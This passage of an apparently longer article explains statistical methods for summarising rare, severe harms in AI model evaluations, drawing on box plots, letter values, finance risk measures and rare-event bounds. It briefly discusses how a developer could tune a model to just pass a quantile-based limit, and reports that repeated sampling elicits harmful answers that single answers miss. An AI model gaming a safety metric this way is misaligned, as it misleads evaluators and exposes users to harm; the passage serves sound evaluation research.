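Limits set in standard deviations can instead flag too few values, because extreme values raise the standard deviation. In an example by Lin and colleagues, seven values lie between −2 and 2 and two are 100. The two large values raise the standard deviation to 44, which puts them 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so a traditional rule with a limit of 1.9 flags neither. Tukey's upper fence is at 5.6 and flags both. The problem gets worse with heavier tails. *Big Outliers Versus Heavy Tails* (2016)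 proves that for many populations with infinite variance, the probability that a given value exceeds a fixed number of standard deviations shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

### When most scores are zero

If more than three quarters of the scores are 0, both quartiles are 0, and so are the interquartile range and all four fences. Any harm then counts as "far out". Assistant A's box plot is a line at 0 with 20 separate points above it, and its 16 minor harms count as far out along with the catastrophe. Assistant B has an upper quartile of 1 and an upper inner fence of 2.5, so none of its 600 harmful conversations falls outside the fences.

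Counting flags can make an assistant seem safer as it gets worse. Suppose 240 of 1,000 conversations have severity 1 and the rest have severity 0. The upper quartile and the upper fence are both 0, so all 240 are flagged. If the number of harmful conversations rises to 260, the upper quartile rises to 1 and the upper fence to 2.5, so no conversations are flagged.

Separating the zeros from the harmful conversations also helps here, because the evaluator can then compute the fences from the harmful ones alone. Among A's 20 harmful conversations, both quartiles are 1, so both upper fences are also 1. They flag four conversations, the three of severity 10 and the one of severity 1,000. Twenty values is a small sample for setting fences, but the evaluator now has a short list of conversations to read.

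### Why the maximum depends on the size of the test

The maximum is the only one of the five numbers that tends to grow as an evaluator collects more data. For Pareto data its typical size is n^(1/a), as before, and lighter tails give much slower growth:

| Population | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (in standard deviations above the mean) | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 |
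| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 100 | 10,000 |

A maximum of 10,000 from a million conversations therefore doesn't indicate a more dangerous assistant than a maximum of 100 from a thousand, and ranking developers by their maximums would penalize those who test most. Suppose two developers test equally safe assistants, one with 1,000 conversations and the other with 10,000. The worst of the 11,000 conversations is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that it is in the larger test is 10/11, or 91%. This holds for any tail shape, as long as there are no ties. Even if the assistant in the larger test were safer, with every severity halved, it would still have the higher maximum 78% of the time at a = 1.5.

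The maximum also varies widely between tests of the same size. For 1,000 conversations with a = 1.5, it falls between about 42 and 1,160 in 95% of samples.

Rescaling the maximum for test size requires knowing the tail exponent. A thousand times as much data multiplies the typical maximum by 100 if the exponent is 1.5, but by 534 if it is 1.1. An evaluator with the full records can compare the tests without knowing the exponent, by drawing many random sets of 1,000 conversations from the larger test and comparing their maxima with the smaller test's maximum. The evaluator can also compare a fixed high quantile, such as the severity that one conversation in 100 exceeds, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not systematically raise it.

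### Letter values

Tukey's letter values are a series of quantiles that starts with the median and the quartiles and continues with the eighths, the sixteenths and so on. Each cuts off about half as much of the data as the one before. Tukey labelled them with letters, but fractions are easier to follow here.

Tukey's rule for finding the quartiles also gives the later letter values. Each position, counted from either end of the sorted data, is found by rounding the previous one down to a whole number, adding 1 and dividing by 2. For 1,000 conversations, the quartiles are at position 250.5, and the next positions are 125.5, 63, 32, 16.5, 8.5 and 4.5.

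The series of letter values has to stop somewhere, because few values lie far out in the tail. Hofmann and colleagues stop when the 95% confidence interval of a letter value reaches the next one. For a letter value at position d, the interval extends over about √(2d) values on each side, and the next letter value is about d/2 values away. The interval stays short of the next letter value only if d is above 8. The first letter value whose interval reaches the next one is the last one shown, and every value beyond it appears individually. With 1,000 conversations the series ends at the 1/256 value, and with a million at the 1/131,072 value. The rule requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

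Hofmann and colleagues draw the series as a row of nested boxes, each narrower than the last. They developed this plot for large data sets, such as 135,605 internet sessions in 32 groups, where ordinary box plots flagged too many points to investigate one by one. Wickham and Hofmann maintain a free version for the statistical software R, *Letter Value 'Boxplots'* (2025).

The spacing of the letter values shows what kind of tail the data have:

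| Population | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 1.53 | 1.86 | 2.15 | 2.42 | 2.66 |
| Exponential | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.77 | 3.47 | 4.16 | 4.85 | 5.55 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 1.59 | 2.52 | 4.00 | 6.35 | 10.1 | 16.0 | 25.4 | 40.3 |

The steps between successive letter values get smaller for normal data and stay the same for exponential data. For Pareto data, each letter value is 2^(1/a) times the one before, or 1.59 times here. For lognormal data, this ratio shrinks slowly, so distinguishing a lognormal from a power law takes many letter values and therefore a lot of data.

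The outer letter values are much less certain than the quartiles. In a Pareto sample of 1,000 with a = 1.5, the standard error of the upper quartile is about 4% of its value, while that of the 1/256 value is about 34%. Estimating the 1/256 value with the same relative precision as the quartile would take 85 times as much data. Hofmann and colleagues give a factor of 15.6 for normal data, using absolute errors, so their figures are too optimistic for heavy tails.

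### Logarithms

On an ordinary scale, one severity of 1,000 squeezes all the others into a thin band near zero. Tukey's remedy was re-expression, or analysing the square roots, logarithms or reciprocals of the data instead of the raw values. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate it with the populations of 3,068 US counties. A few very large counties dominate the plot of the raw figures, but on a logarithmic scale the distribution is nearly symmetric, with a slightly longer right tail.

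Taking logarithms before or after finding a quantile gives the same result, apart from small differences when the quantile averages two neighbouring values. For example, the logarithm of the upper quartile is the upper quartile of the logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, the letter values of Pareto data are evenly spaced, so a power law is easy to recognize.

The fences do not carry over to the logarithmic scale in the same way. Logarithms of Pareto data follow an exponential distribution, so the inner fence flags 4.8% of them whatever the exponent. With a = 1.5, the fence is at a severity of 4.5 on the original scale and the equivalent of 7.6 on the logarithmic scale, so a conversation of severity 6 is outside the first fence but inside the second. The toxicity scores that lost their heavy tail under a logit transform depended on scale in a similar way.

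Zero has no logarithm, so taking logarithms fails for the 98% of scores that are zeros. A common workaround is to add 1 first, but the result then depends on the unit of measurement. On the scale log₁₀(1 + x), a severity of 1 is 0.30 above a severity of 0, and a severity of 10 is a further 0.74 above that. If the evaluators recorded the same severities in hundredths, as 0, 100 and 1,000, the two gaps would be 2.00 and 1.00. Minor harm would then be further from no harm than from moderate harm. For the internet sessions, Hofmann and colleagues used log(1 + √x), which also accepts zeros and depends on the unit.

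Late in his career, Tukey often used a hybrid for counts, which Hoaglin describes. It uses a square root up to the median M and a logarithm above it, joined so that the value and the slope match at M:

2√(Mx) − M for x ≤ M

M + M · log(x/M) for x ≥ M

The formula breaks down for assistant A because M is 0. An evaluator could instead set M to 1, the median of the harmful conversations. Severities of 0, 1, 10 and 1,000 would become −1, 1, 3.3 and 7.9, which fit comfortably on one plot.

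Logarithms help show the shape of the data, but they are not suited to adding up harm. Averaging logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is never above the ordinary mean and can be far below it. The base-10 logarithms of A's 20 harmful severities are sixteen 0s, three 1s and one 3. Their average is 0.3, which converts back to 2.0. Multiplying that by 20 gives 40, but the actual total is 1,046. For a Pareto population the geometric mean is e^(1/a), so at a = 1.1 it is 2.5, while the ordinary mean is 11. Recovering the ordinary mean from averaged logarithms again requires an assumption about the tail.

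### Assistant A's summary with its tail included

With letter values added, the summaries of the two invented assistants look like this:

| Share of conversations beyond | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (median) | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 (upper quartile) | 0 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/64 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/128 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/256 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Listed individually | 10, 10, 10, 1,000 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
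| Share with any harm | 2% | 60% |
| Mean severity | 1.046 | 0.6 |

A is better than B up to and including the 1/32 value, equal to B at the next two values, and worse beyond them. The original five numbers also show that A has better quartiles and a worse maximum, but they don't show that the order changes only within the worst 2% of conversations.

A's 1/256 value of 5.5 is the average of a 10 and a 1, so one more conversation of severity 10 would raise it to 10, and one fewer would lower it to 1. The letter values also do not include the catastrophe, so the list of individual conversations is essential. The four conversations on it account for 1,030 of A's 1,046 units of harm, and an evaluator can read all four in an hour.

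A test of a million conversations at the same rates would include about 1,000 catastrophes. Only about 488 conversations would lie beyond the 1/2,048 letter value, so the letter values would include the catastrophic severity of 1,000.

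## Can one number be both robust and sensitive to the tail?

Banks, like AI assistants, have small gains or losses on most days and very large losses on a few. Regulators still want a single number for each bank so that they can set how much capital it must hold. Since the late 1990s, finance researchers have argued over whether that number should be a high quantile, which is robust, or an average of the worst outcomes, which is sensitive to the tail.

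### Three measures of the tail

All three measures depend on a level q, such as 99%. The first is the quantile Q(q), or value-at-risk. Expected shortfall is the average of the worst share 1 − q of outcomes, which is also the average of all the quantiles above level q:

ES(q) = 1/(1 − q) × (integral of Q(u) for u from q to 1)

Median shortfall is the median of the same worst share.

The worst 1% of assistant A's 1,000 conversations is ten conversations. Six have severity 1, three have severity 10 and one has severity 1,000. The 99% quantile is the severity of the 990th conversation, counting from the least severe, which is 1. Expected shortfall at the same level is the mean of the worst ten severities, which is 1,036 / 10 = 103.6. The median of those ten is 1. For assistant B, all three measures are 1.

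The results for A depend heavily on the level:

| Level q | Conversations in the worst share | Quantile | Median shortfall | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 20.9 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 103.6 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 1 | 10 | 206.2 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Expected shortfall reflects the catastrophe at every level. Median shortfall misses it until the worst share has shrunk to a single conversation.

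For a Pareto population, the values above any threshold again follow a Pareto distribution, so the two shortfalls are fixed multiples of the quantile. Expected shortfall is a/(a − 1) times the quantile and median shortfall is 2^(1/a) times the quantile. At the 99% level this gives:

| Pareto exponent a | Quantile | Median shortfall | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 34.2 | 64.6 |
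| 1.1 | 65.8 | 124 | 724 |
| 0.74 | 504 | 1,287 | infinite |

Henderson and colleagues estimated the last exponent for victims of cyber events. At that exponent, expected shortfall is infinite for the same reason as the mean. When it is finite, it converges as slowly as the mean. At a = 1.5, a tenfold gain in accuracy takes 1,000 times as much data for expected shortfall, but only 100 times as much for median shortfall.

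### How one added loss changes each measure

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) brought Hampel's ideas into this debate in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*. They started with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives, supplied by the French bank Société Générale. At the 99% level, the quantile was $8.887 million and expected shortfall was $9.291 million, so a bank would have needed almost the same capital under either measure. They then added one more loss and varied its size. Expected shortfall rose steadily as the added loss grew, while the quantile hardly moved.

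The influence curves explain the difference. Let f be the density of the losses at the quantile Q. For an added loss x above Q, the influence on the quantile is

q / f(Q)

and the influence on expected shortfall is

(x − Q)/(1 − q) + Q − ES

The first expression does not contain x, so the size of the added loss doesn't matter once it exceeds Q. The second grows linearly with x, without limit. By this formula, adding a loss of $20 million to the bank's 1,000 scenarios raises expected shortfall by about $1.1 million, or 12%. Adding a loss of $200 million instead roughly triples expected shortfall. In both cases the quantile moves only to the next larger loss already in the record.

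The quantile is stable unless few losses lie near it. The density f(Q) in the denominator is then small, which makes the quantile very sensitive. If exactly 1% of an assistant's conversations are catastrophes of severity 1,000 and the rest are harmless, the 99% quantile of a sample is 0 or 1,000, depending on luck. Bernstein's medians jumped for the same reason. Cont and colleagues therefore prove robustness only for populations in which the quantile at the chosen level is unique.

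The method of estimation matters as much as the choice of measure. Many banks assume a distribution, fit it to their data and calculate the quantile from the fit. Cont and colleagues show that this destroys the quantile's robustness:

| Method | Effect of an added loss x on the quantile | Effect on expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the data | bounded | grows like x |
| Fitted Laplace distribution | grows like x | grows like x |
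| Fitted normal distribution | grows like x² | grows like x² |

If we fit a normal distribution with mean zero to assistant A's severities, its standard deviation is 31.6. Its 99% quantile is therefore 2.33 × 31.6, or 73.6, while the 99% quantile of the data is 1.

### Why subadditivity conflicts with robustness

The main argument for expected shortfall is that it is subadditive, which means that the risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks:

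risk(X + Y) ≤ risk(X) + risk(Y)

If a risk measure is subadditive, a bank can add up the figures from its departments to get an upper bound on its overall risk. Philippe Artzner and colleagues made subadditivity one of four requirements for a "coherent" risk measure in 1999. The other three are uncontroversial: larger losses mean more risk, doubling a position doubles its risk, and a dollar of extra reserves reduces the risk by a dollar.

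Quantiles can violate subadditivity badly. Suppose a user has 20 independent conversations with assistant A, at the rates observed in the test. The 99% quantile of each conversation is 1, so the quantiles sum to 20. But the chance that at least one of the 20 is a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^20, or 2.0%, so the 99% quantile of the user's total severity is 1,000. The sum of the separate quantiles underestimates it by a factor of 50. Adding up expected shortfalls instead gives a valid upper bound. The 20 separate values sum to 2,072, and the expected shortfall of the total is about 1,020.

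Cont and colleagues prove that no weighted average of quantiles, a class that includes the mean, individual quantiles and expected shortfall, can be both subadditive and robust. A subadditive measure in this class never gives a higher quantile less weight than a lower one. A robust measure gives no weight to quantiles near the top, because one extreme value can move them without limit. Meeting both conditions would require zero weight on every quantile, which is impossible for a weighted average.

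They propose a compromise, the average of the quantiles between two levels, which gives up subadditivity. It is expected shortfall with the top trimmed off. Between 99% and 99.9%, it averages A's second- to tenth-worst conversations and equals 4.0. The result is indistinguishable from expected shortfall only if the trimmed part is much smaller than one observation, though they say that anything smaller than one is enough. Trimming the top 0.05% of A's data, or half a conversation, lowers the figure from 103.6 to 56.4.

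Critics of subadditivity argue that banks do not need it. *Risk Measures*, a review of the dispute by He, Kou and Peng (2022), points out that a merger can create risk. If Barings Bank had run its Singapore business as a separate company, that unit's losses in 1995 would not have sunk the whole bank. The review also cites proofs that quantiles at a high enough level are subadditive for most heavy-tailed losses.

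Two independent Pareto losses with the same tail index a illustrate why. Far out in the tail, their sum is usually large because one of them is large, so the sum is about twice as likely as a single loss to exceed a high threshold. Doubling the probability multiplies the quantile by 2^(1/a). For a = 1.5 the factor is 1.59, which is less than 2, so the combined quantile is below the sum of the separate ones. For a = 0.74 the factor is 2.55, which is more than 2, so the quantile is not subadditive. With tails that heavy, spreading money over several risks can make a very large loss more likely.

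Choosing a high enough level requires knowing how rare the worst events are. The quantile failed for the user with 20 conversations because A's catastrophes occur in only 0.1% of conversations, too few to affect the 99% quantile of a single conversation. At the 99.95% level, the quantile of a single conversation is 1,000, but the sum of 20 such quantiles is far above the quantile of the user's total.

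### Degrees of robustness

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, objected to the definition of robustness behind these results. Hampel's classical definition requires that a small change in the population cause only a small change in the distribution of the estimates, and the dispute is over what counts as small. The definition uses distances such as the Lévy distance, which mainly compares probabilities and is almost unaffected by how far out the extreme values lie.

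If Assistant A's worst conversation had been harmless, the share of its conversations at or below any given severity would change by at most 0.001. The Lévy distance between the two versions of A is therefore at most 0.001, whether the catastrophe has severity 1,000 or a billion. A measure that is robust in the classical sense must give both versions nearly the same value, so even the ordinary mean is not robust in that sense. Krätschmer and colleagues consider this required insensitivity to the tail a serious defect in risk measurement, since the financial crisis had shown how costly misjudging the tail can be.

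They replace the division into robust and non-robust measures with a scale. Their distance between two populations adds the difference between the averages of |x|^p, so populations with different tails are no longer close. A larger p makes the distance more sensitive to the tail. For each risk measure, they look for the smallest p at which small changes in the population have only small effects, and define the measure's index of robustness as 1/p. For the risk measures they study, this p is also the smallest power whose average must be finite for the measure to be finite.

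| Measure | Index of robustness | What must be finite |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile, median shortfall | infinite | nothing |
| Mean, expected shortfall | 1 | the mean |
| Mean plus a multiple of the downside standard deviation | 1/2 | the variance |
| Maximum | 0 | the largest possible value |

No convex risk measure, and therefore no coherent one, can have an index above 1. On this scale, expected shortfall is less robust than the quantile, as robust as the mean, and more robust than anything based on a standard deviation. With a = 1.5, for instance, expected shortfall is finite but the standard deviation is infinite.

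The new scale does not protect expected shortfall from errors in the data. It applies to families of populations whose tails are under common control. A grader who types 1,000,000 instead of 1,000 still raises A's expected shortfall from 103.6 to 100,003.6. The breakdown point of expected shortfall is 0, compared with 1% for the 99% quantile and 0.5% for the 99% median shortfall.

### The case for median shortfall

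Steven Kou, Xianhua Peng and Chris Heyde proposed median shortfall in 2013 as a measure that looks beyond the quantile and is still robust. It turns out to be another quantile. If F(x) is the share of all outcomes at or below x, then the share of the worst outcomes at or below x is (F(x) − q)/(1 − q). This reaches one half when F(x) reaches (1 + q)/2, so

MS(q) = Q((1 + q)/2)

The 99% median shortfall is the 99.5% quantile, and the 99% quantile is the 98% median shortfall. A regulator who switches between the 99% quantile and the 99% median shortfall is therefore still using a quantile, only at a different level.

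He and colleagues defend median shortfall mainly as a tool for regulators, who must apply the same rule to many firms. Two banks with identical portfolios should have to hold about the same capital, even if they use different statistical models. Expected shortfall depends on the far tail, where no one can tell from the data which model is right. They cite a finding that even 5,000 observations, or about 20 years of daily data, may not be enough to distinguish an exponential tail from a power law. Under expected shortfall, a bank could therefore reduce its capital requirement by choosing whichever model gives the lower figure.

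Auditors of AI systems would face a similar problem. Suppose two auditors each test assistant A with 1,000 new conversations. The first may well find no catastrophe (a 37% chance), and the second may find two (an 18% chance). If the other results match the original test, the first auditor reports an expected shortfall of 3.7 and the second reports 203.5. Both report a median shortfall of 1, which doesn't reflect the catastrophes the second auditor found.

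He and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that expected shortfall can hide extreme events too. They construct a series of populations in which the largest loss grows larger and rarer while expected shortfall stays the same. Similarly, an expected shortfall of 103.6 could come from ten conversations of severity 103.6 each. This is a good reason to report another measure alongside expected shortfall, but only weak support for replacing it with median shortfall. Reporting both measures distinguishes A from the ten equally bad conversations. A's median shortfall is 1, so its expected shortfall must come from less than half of the worst conversations, whereas the ten equally bad conversations would give 103.6 for both.

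The remaining argument for median shortfall is that it is elicitable, meaning that some scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting its true value. For the mean, one such rule penalizes squared errors. For the 99% quantile, the penalty is 99 points for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 1 point for each unit by which it falls short. No such rule exists for expected shortfall alone, so a regulator cannot rank two forecasts of it by their average score. In *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, Kou and Peng (2014) prove that median shortfall is the only tail measure that is elicitable and also satisfies a set of economic axioms, which do not include subadditivity. The objection to expected shortfall weakened somewhat in 2016, when Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed that a scoring rule can evaluate forecasts of expected shortfall and the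 quantile together.

### What the Basel Committee chose

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank capital. In *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, it replaced value-at-risk, the 99% quantile of losses, with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level for banks that use their own models. It did so mainly because value-at-risk does not capture the size of losses beyond the quantile. Under value-at-risk, a bank can hold positions that rarely lose money but lose a great deal when they do, without needing more capital.

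For normally distributed losses, the change makes almost no difference. The 99% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. The new rule requires more as the tail gets heavier. For a Pareto population, the 97.5% expected shortfall is 11% higher than the 99% quantile at a = 3 and 63% higher at a = 1.5.

The Committee still requires banks to check their models against a quantile, by counting the days on which losses exceed the predicted value-at-risk. If a 99% quantile is correct, losses should exceed it on about 1% of days, which is easy to verify. So a regulator can set requirements with a measure that is sensitive to the tail and use a quantile to test the models behind it.

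### Robust fits as a diagnostic

Robust methods can also help analyze extremes, though they don't supply the final figure. Dell’Aquila and Embrechts (2006), in *Extremes and robustness*, fitted the same extreme-value model twice, once by maximum likelihood and once with a robust method, and looked at where the results differed. The robust method limits how much any single value can affect the fit. It also gives each value a weight, and a low weight marks a value that does not match the pattern of the others.

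Robust fitting does not automatically reduce the weight of large values. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts simulated 300 values, about 95% from a skewed distribution with a long right tail and the rest from a narrow cluster at its lower end. The robust fit reduced the weight of the small values in the cluster but not the weight of the large values, because the large values matched the model.

They then applied the method to 2,156 Danish fire insurance losses of more than 1 million kroner, from 1980 to 1990. Of these, 109 exceeded a threshold of 10 million kroner. Maximum likelihood gave a tail index ξ of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.13. The robust fit gave 0.37, with a standard error of 0.11, because it greatly reduced the weight of some of the largest fires. The generalized Pareto formula converts the two fits into tail measures:

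| Measure, in millions of kroner | Maximum likelihood | Robust fit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% quantile | 27 | 26 |
| 99% expected shortfall | 59 | 47 |
| 99.9% quantile | 95 | 74 |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | 195 | 124 |

The choice of method hardly affects the 99% quantile, but it changes expected shortfall by a quarter at the 99% level and by more than half at the 99.9% level. An analyst who ran only one fit would not know how much the expected shortfall depends on a few fires.

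An insurer has to pay for the largest fires whether or not they fit a model, and Dell'Aquila and Embrechts do not recommend the robust figures as the correct ones. They advise the analyst to decide how to treat those fires, or whether to change the model, and to state the decision openly. An AI evaluator can likewise use the weights to pick out conversations to read before deciding whether each is a grading error, a separate type of failure or an ordinary extreme of a heavy tail.

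### What happens when someone optimizes the measure

The comparison so far has applied each measure to the same losses. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, argue that this never happens in practice. Once a regulator announces a measure, banks choose positions that look good under it, so a bank regulated by a quantile will hold different positions from one regulated by expected shortfall. The question is whether a position that is optimal under the bank's model remains nearly as good when the true distribution differs slightly from the model.

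In the simple problems they analyse, optimizing a quantile generally gives fragile results while optimizing expected shortfall generally gives robust ones, which is the opposite of the usual view.

The reason is that the optimizer has an incentive to move losses just beyond the quantile, where their size no longer counts. Suppose a bank can earn a fee by insuring someone against an event that costs $100 million and has a probability of 0.9% in the bank's model. If the true probability is 1.1%, the measures change as follows:

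| Measure at the 99% level | Model (0.9%) | Reality (1.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile | $0 | $100 million |
| Expected shortfall | $90 million | $100 million |

A bank that minimizes the quantile sees no risk in the contract and can sell as much of this insurance as it likes. A small error in the model then exposes the bank to the full loss. Expected shortfall was already 90% of the loss, so a bank that used it would have had little reason to rely on the exact probability.

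Embrechts and colleagues study financial positions, so applying their work to AI developers is an inference. If a regulator required the 99% quantile of severity to be no higher than 1, assistant A would pass, and its developer would gain nothing under the rule by preventing the catastrophe. A developer could also train a model until just under 1% of test conversations were seriously harmful, and ignore how harmful those were. If real users wrote slightly harder prompts than the testers, the share could rise above 1%, and the quantile would then jump. A limit on expected shortfall would give the developer a reason to reduce the worst harms as well, as long as the test was large enough to find them.

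### Expected shortfall in AI evaluation

AI researchers have borrowed these tools from finance. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2024), an early example by Apoorva Nitsure and colleagues at IBM, compares language models by stochastic dominance, which uses the whole distribution of scores. First-order dominance requires one model to be at least as good as the other at every quantile. Second-order dominance requires its expected shortfall to be at least as good at every level, from the average of all outputs to the single worst one. The paper adds statistical tests for both and applies them to how well models follow instructions and how toxic their outputs are.

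Neither of the two invented assistants dominates the other in the first-order sense, because A has the better median and B has the better maximum. But B's expected shortfall is lower than A's at every level, so B dominates A in the second-order sense. This ranking again depends on the severity of one conversation. If the evaluators had scored A's catastrophe at 100, A would have the lower mean and B the lower 99% expected shortfall, so neither would dominate in the second-order sense.

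Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, made expected shortfall their main measure of a language model's social harm. They gave 11 models the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three judge models rated every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, and the researchers combined the judges' ratings into a score h between 0 and 1 for each of the four. They then combined the four scores into one risk score:

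L = −log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄)

They ranked the models by the expected shortfall of L at the 95% level, which is the average over roughly the 45 worst prompts for each model. The last column of this table follows from the other two:

| Model | Mean | Expected shortfall (95%) | Share of total risk in the worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
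| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

Abhishek and colleagues' own table does not support their conclusions that averages hide large differences in the tail and that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. Expected shortfall and the mean rank the models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, and those two models' confidence intervals overlap on both measures. Any two models that differ at least twofold in expected shortfall have means that differ by a factor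 of at least 2.8.

They also write that the models are much further apart in expected shortfall than in the mean. The absolute gap between the best and worst models is wider for expected shortfall, at 6.7 compared with 2.0 for the mean, but this is unsurprising because expected shortfall is always at least as large as the mean. The mean separates the models more in relative terms. The worst model's mean is 13.6 times the best model's, while its expected shortfall is 5.0 times the best model's. An appendix presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as a "decision flip", in which the two measures lead to different choices, but the models rank seventh and eighth on both.

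Expected shortfall was also less precise than the mean, since it uses about a twentieth of the answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% interval for expected shortfall runs from 6.9 to 10.2, about 20% in either direction. The interval for the mean runs from 2.00 to 2.31, about 7% in either direction.

The scale of L adds another uncertainty, because the effect of a top score of 1 on expected shortfall depends on an arbitrary constant. The logarithm would be infinite for a score of 1, so the researchers added one millionth to each 1 − h. A score of 0.9 then contributes 2.3 to L, 0.99 contributes 4.6, and 1 contributes 13.8. If they had added one thousandth instead, a score of 1 would contribute 6.9.

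The mean and expected shortfall probably agree so well because SHARP's prompts are meant to provoke harmful answers, and the weaker models gave such answers often. For Llama 3.1 405B, 81% of the total risk lies outside the worst 5% of prompts, so its mean is high for much the same reason as its expected shortfall. For assistant A, all of the harm lies within the worst 2% of conversations, and nearly all of it in one conversation. SHARP's results do not show whether any of the 11 models has rare failures like assistant A's. A failure that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 has only a 9% chance of appearing in a test of 901 prompts, and if it does not appear, expected shortfall misses it just as the median does.

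## How can harms too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

If evaluators find no harm in 10,000 conversations, every summary of the severities is 0, including the mean, the maximum and expected shortfall at any level, so it makes no difference whether they choose a robust summary or a tail-sensitive one. The test is still informative, because a common harm would probably have appeared in that many conversations.

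### The rule of three

Suppose each conversation is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations contain no harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step holds because log(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

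With 10,000 harmless conversations, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3 in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, that rate would mean 300,000 harms a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, which would raise the number to 750,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one harm per billion requests, evaluators would need 3 billion conversations without a single harm.

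The trials also have to be independent. If evaluators send 100 queries 100 times each, they learn a lot about those 100 queries, but as a sample of everything users might ask, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 10,000, so the bound is closer to 3 in 100.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often harm happens, but not on how bad it is. If severity can't exceed 1,000, then 10,000 harmless conversations give an upper bound on mean severity per conversation of 3/10,000 × 1,000, or 0.3. If severity has no maximum, no number of harmless conversations can give an upper bound on the mean.

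### Exact intervals for a few harms

When a test contains a few harms, the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, replaces the rule of three. Its lower end is the harm rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many harms as were observed, and its upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at most that many.

| Harms in 10,000 conversations | 95% interval for the rate, per 10,000 |
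|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The first row has 3.7 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end.

The textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, fails for such small counts. With one harm in 10,000 it gives an interval of −1 to 3 per 10,000, and with none it gives an interval of zero width. The bootstrap also gives zero width when there are no harms, since resampling zeros produces only zeros. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wilson interval for plain sampling. This approximate interval never goes below zero, and with no harms in 10,000 its upper limit is 3.8 per 10,000.

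Assistant A had one catastrophe in 1,000 conversations, which gives an exact interval of 0.025 to 5.6 per 1,000 for its catastrophe rate. A is worse than assistant B on average if its rate exceeds 0.554 per 1,000, so the interval is compatible with either ranking. B had no catastrophes in 1,000 conversations, but its rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, which would add 3 to its mean of 0.6. If the two assistants had the same catastrophe rate, a single catastrophe would be equally likely to appear in either test.

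### One query, many answers

Most safety tests collect a single answer to each query. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer the next time it is sent. A single answer therefore reveals very little about the query-level risk, the probability that the query gets a harmful answer.

Rico Angell and colleagues measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026). They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety benchmark, without any tricks for getting around a model's safety training. For each request, they collected one answer by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, and then drew 10,000 random answers. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

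| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

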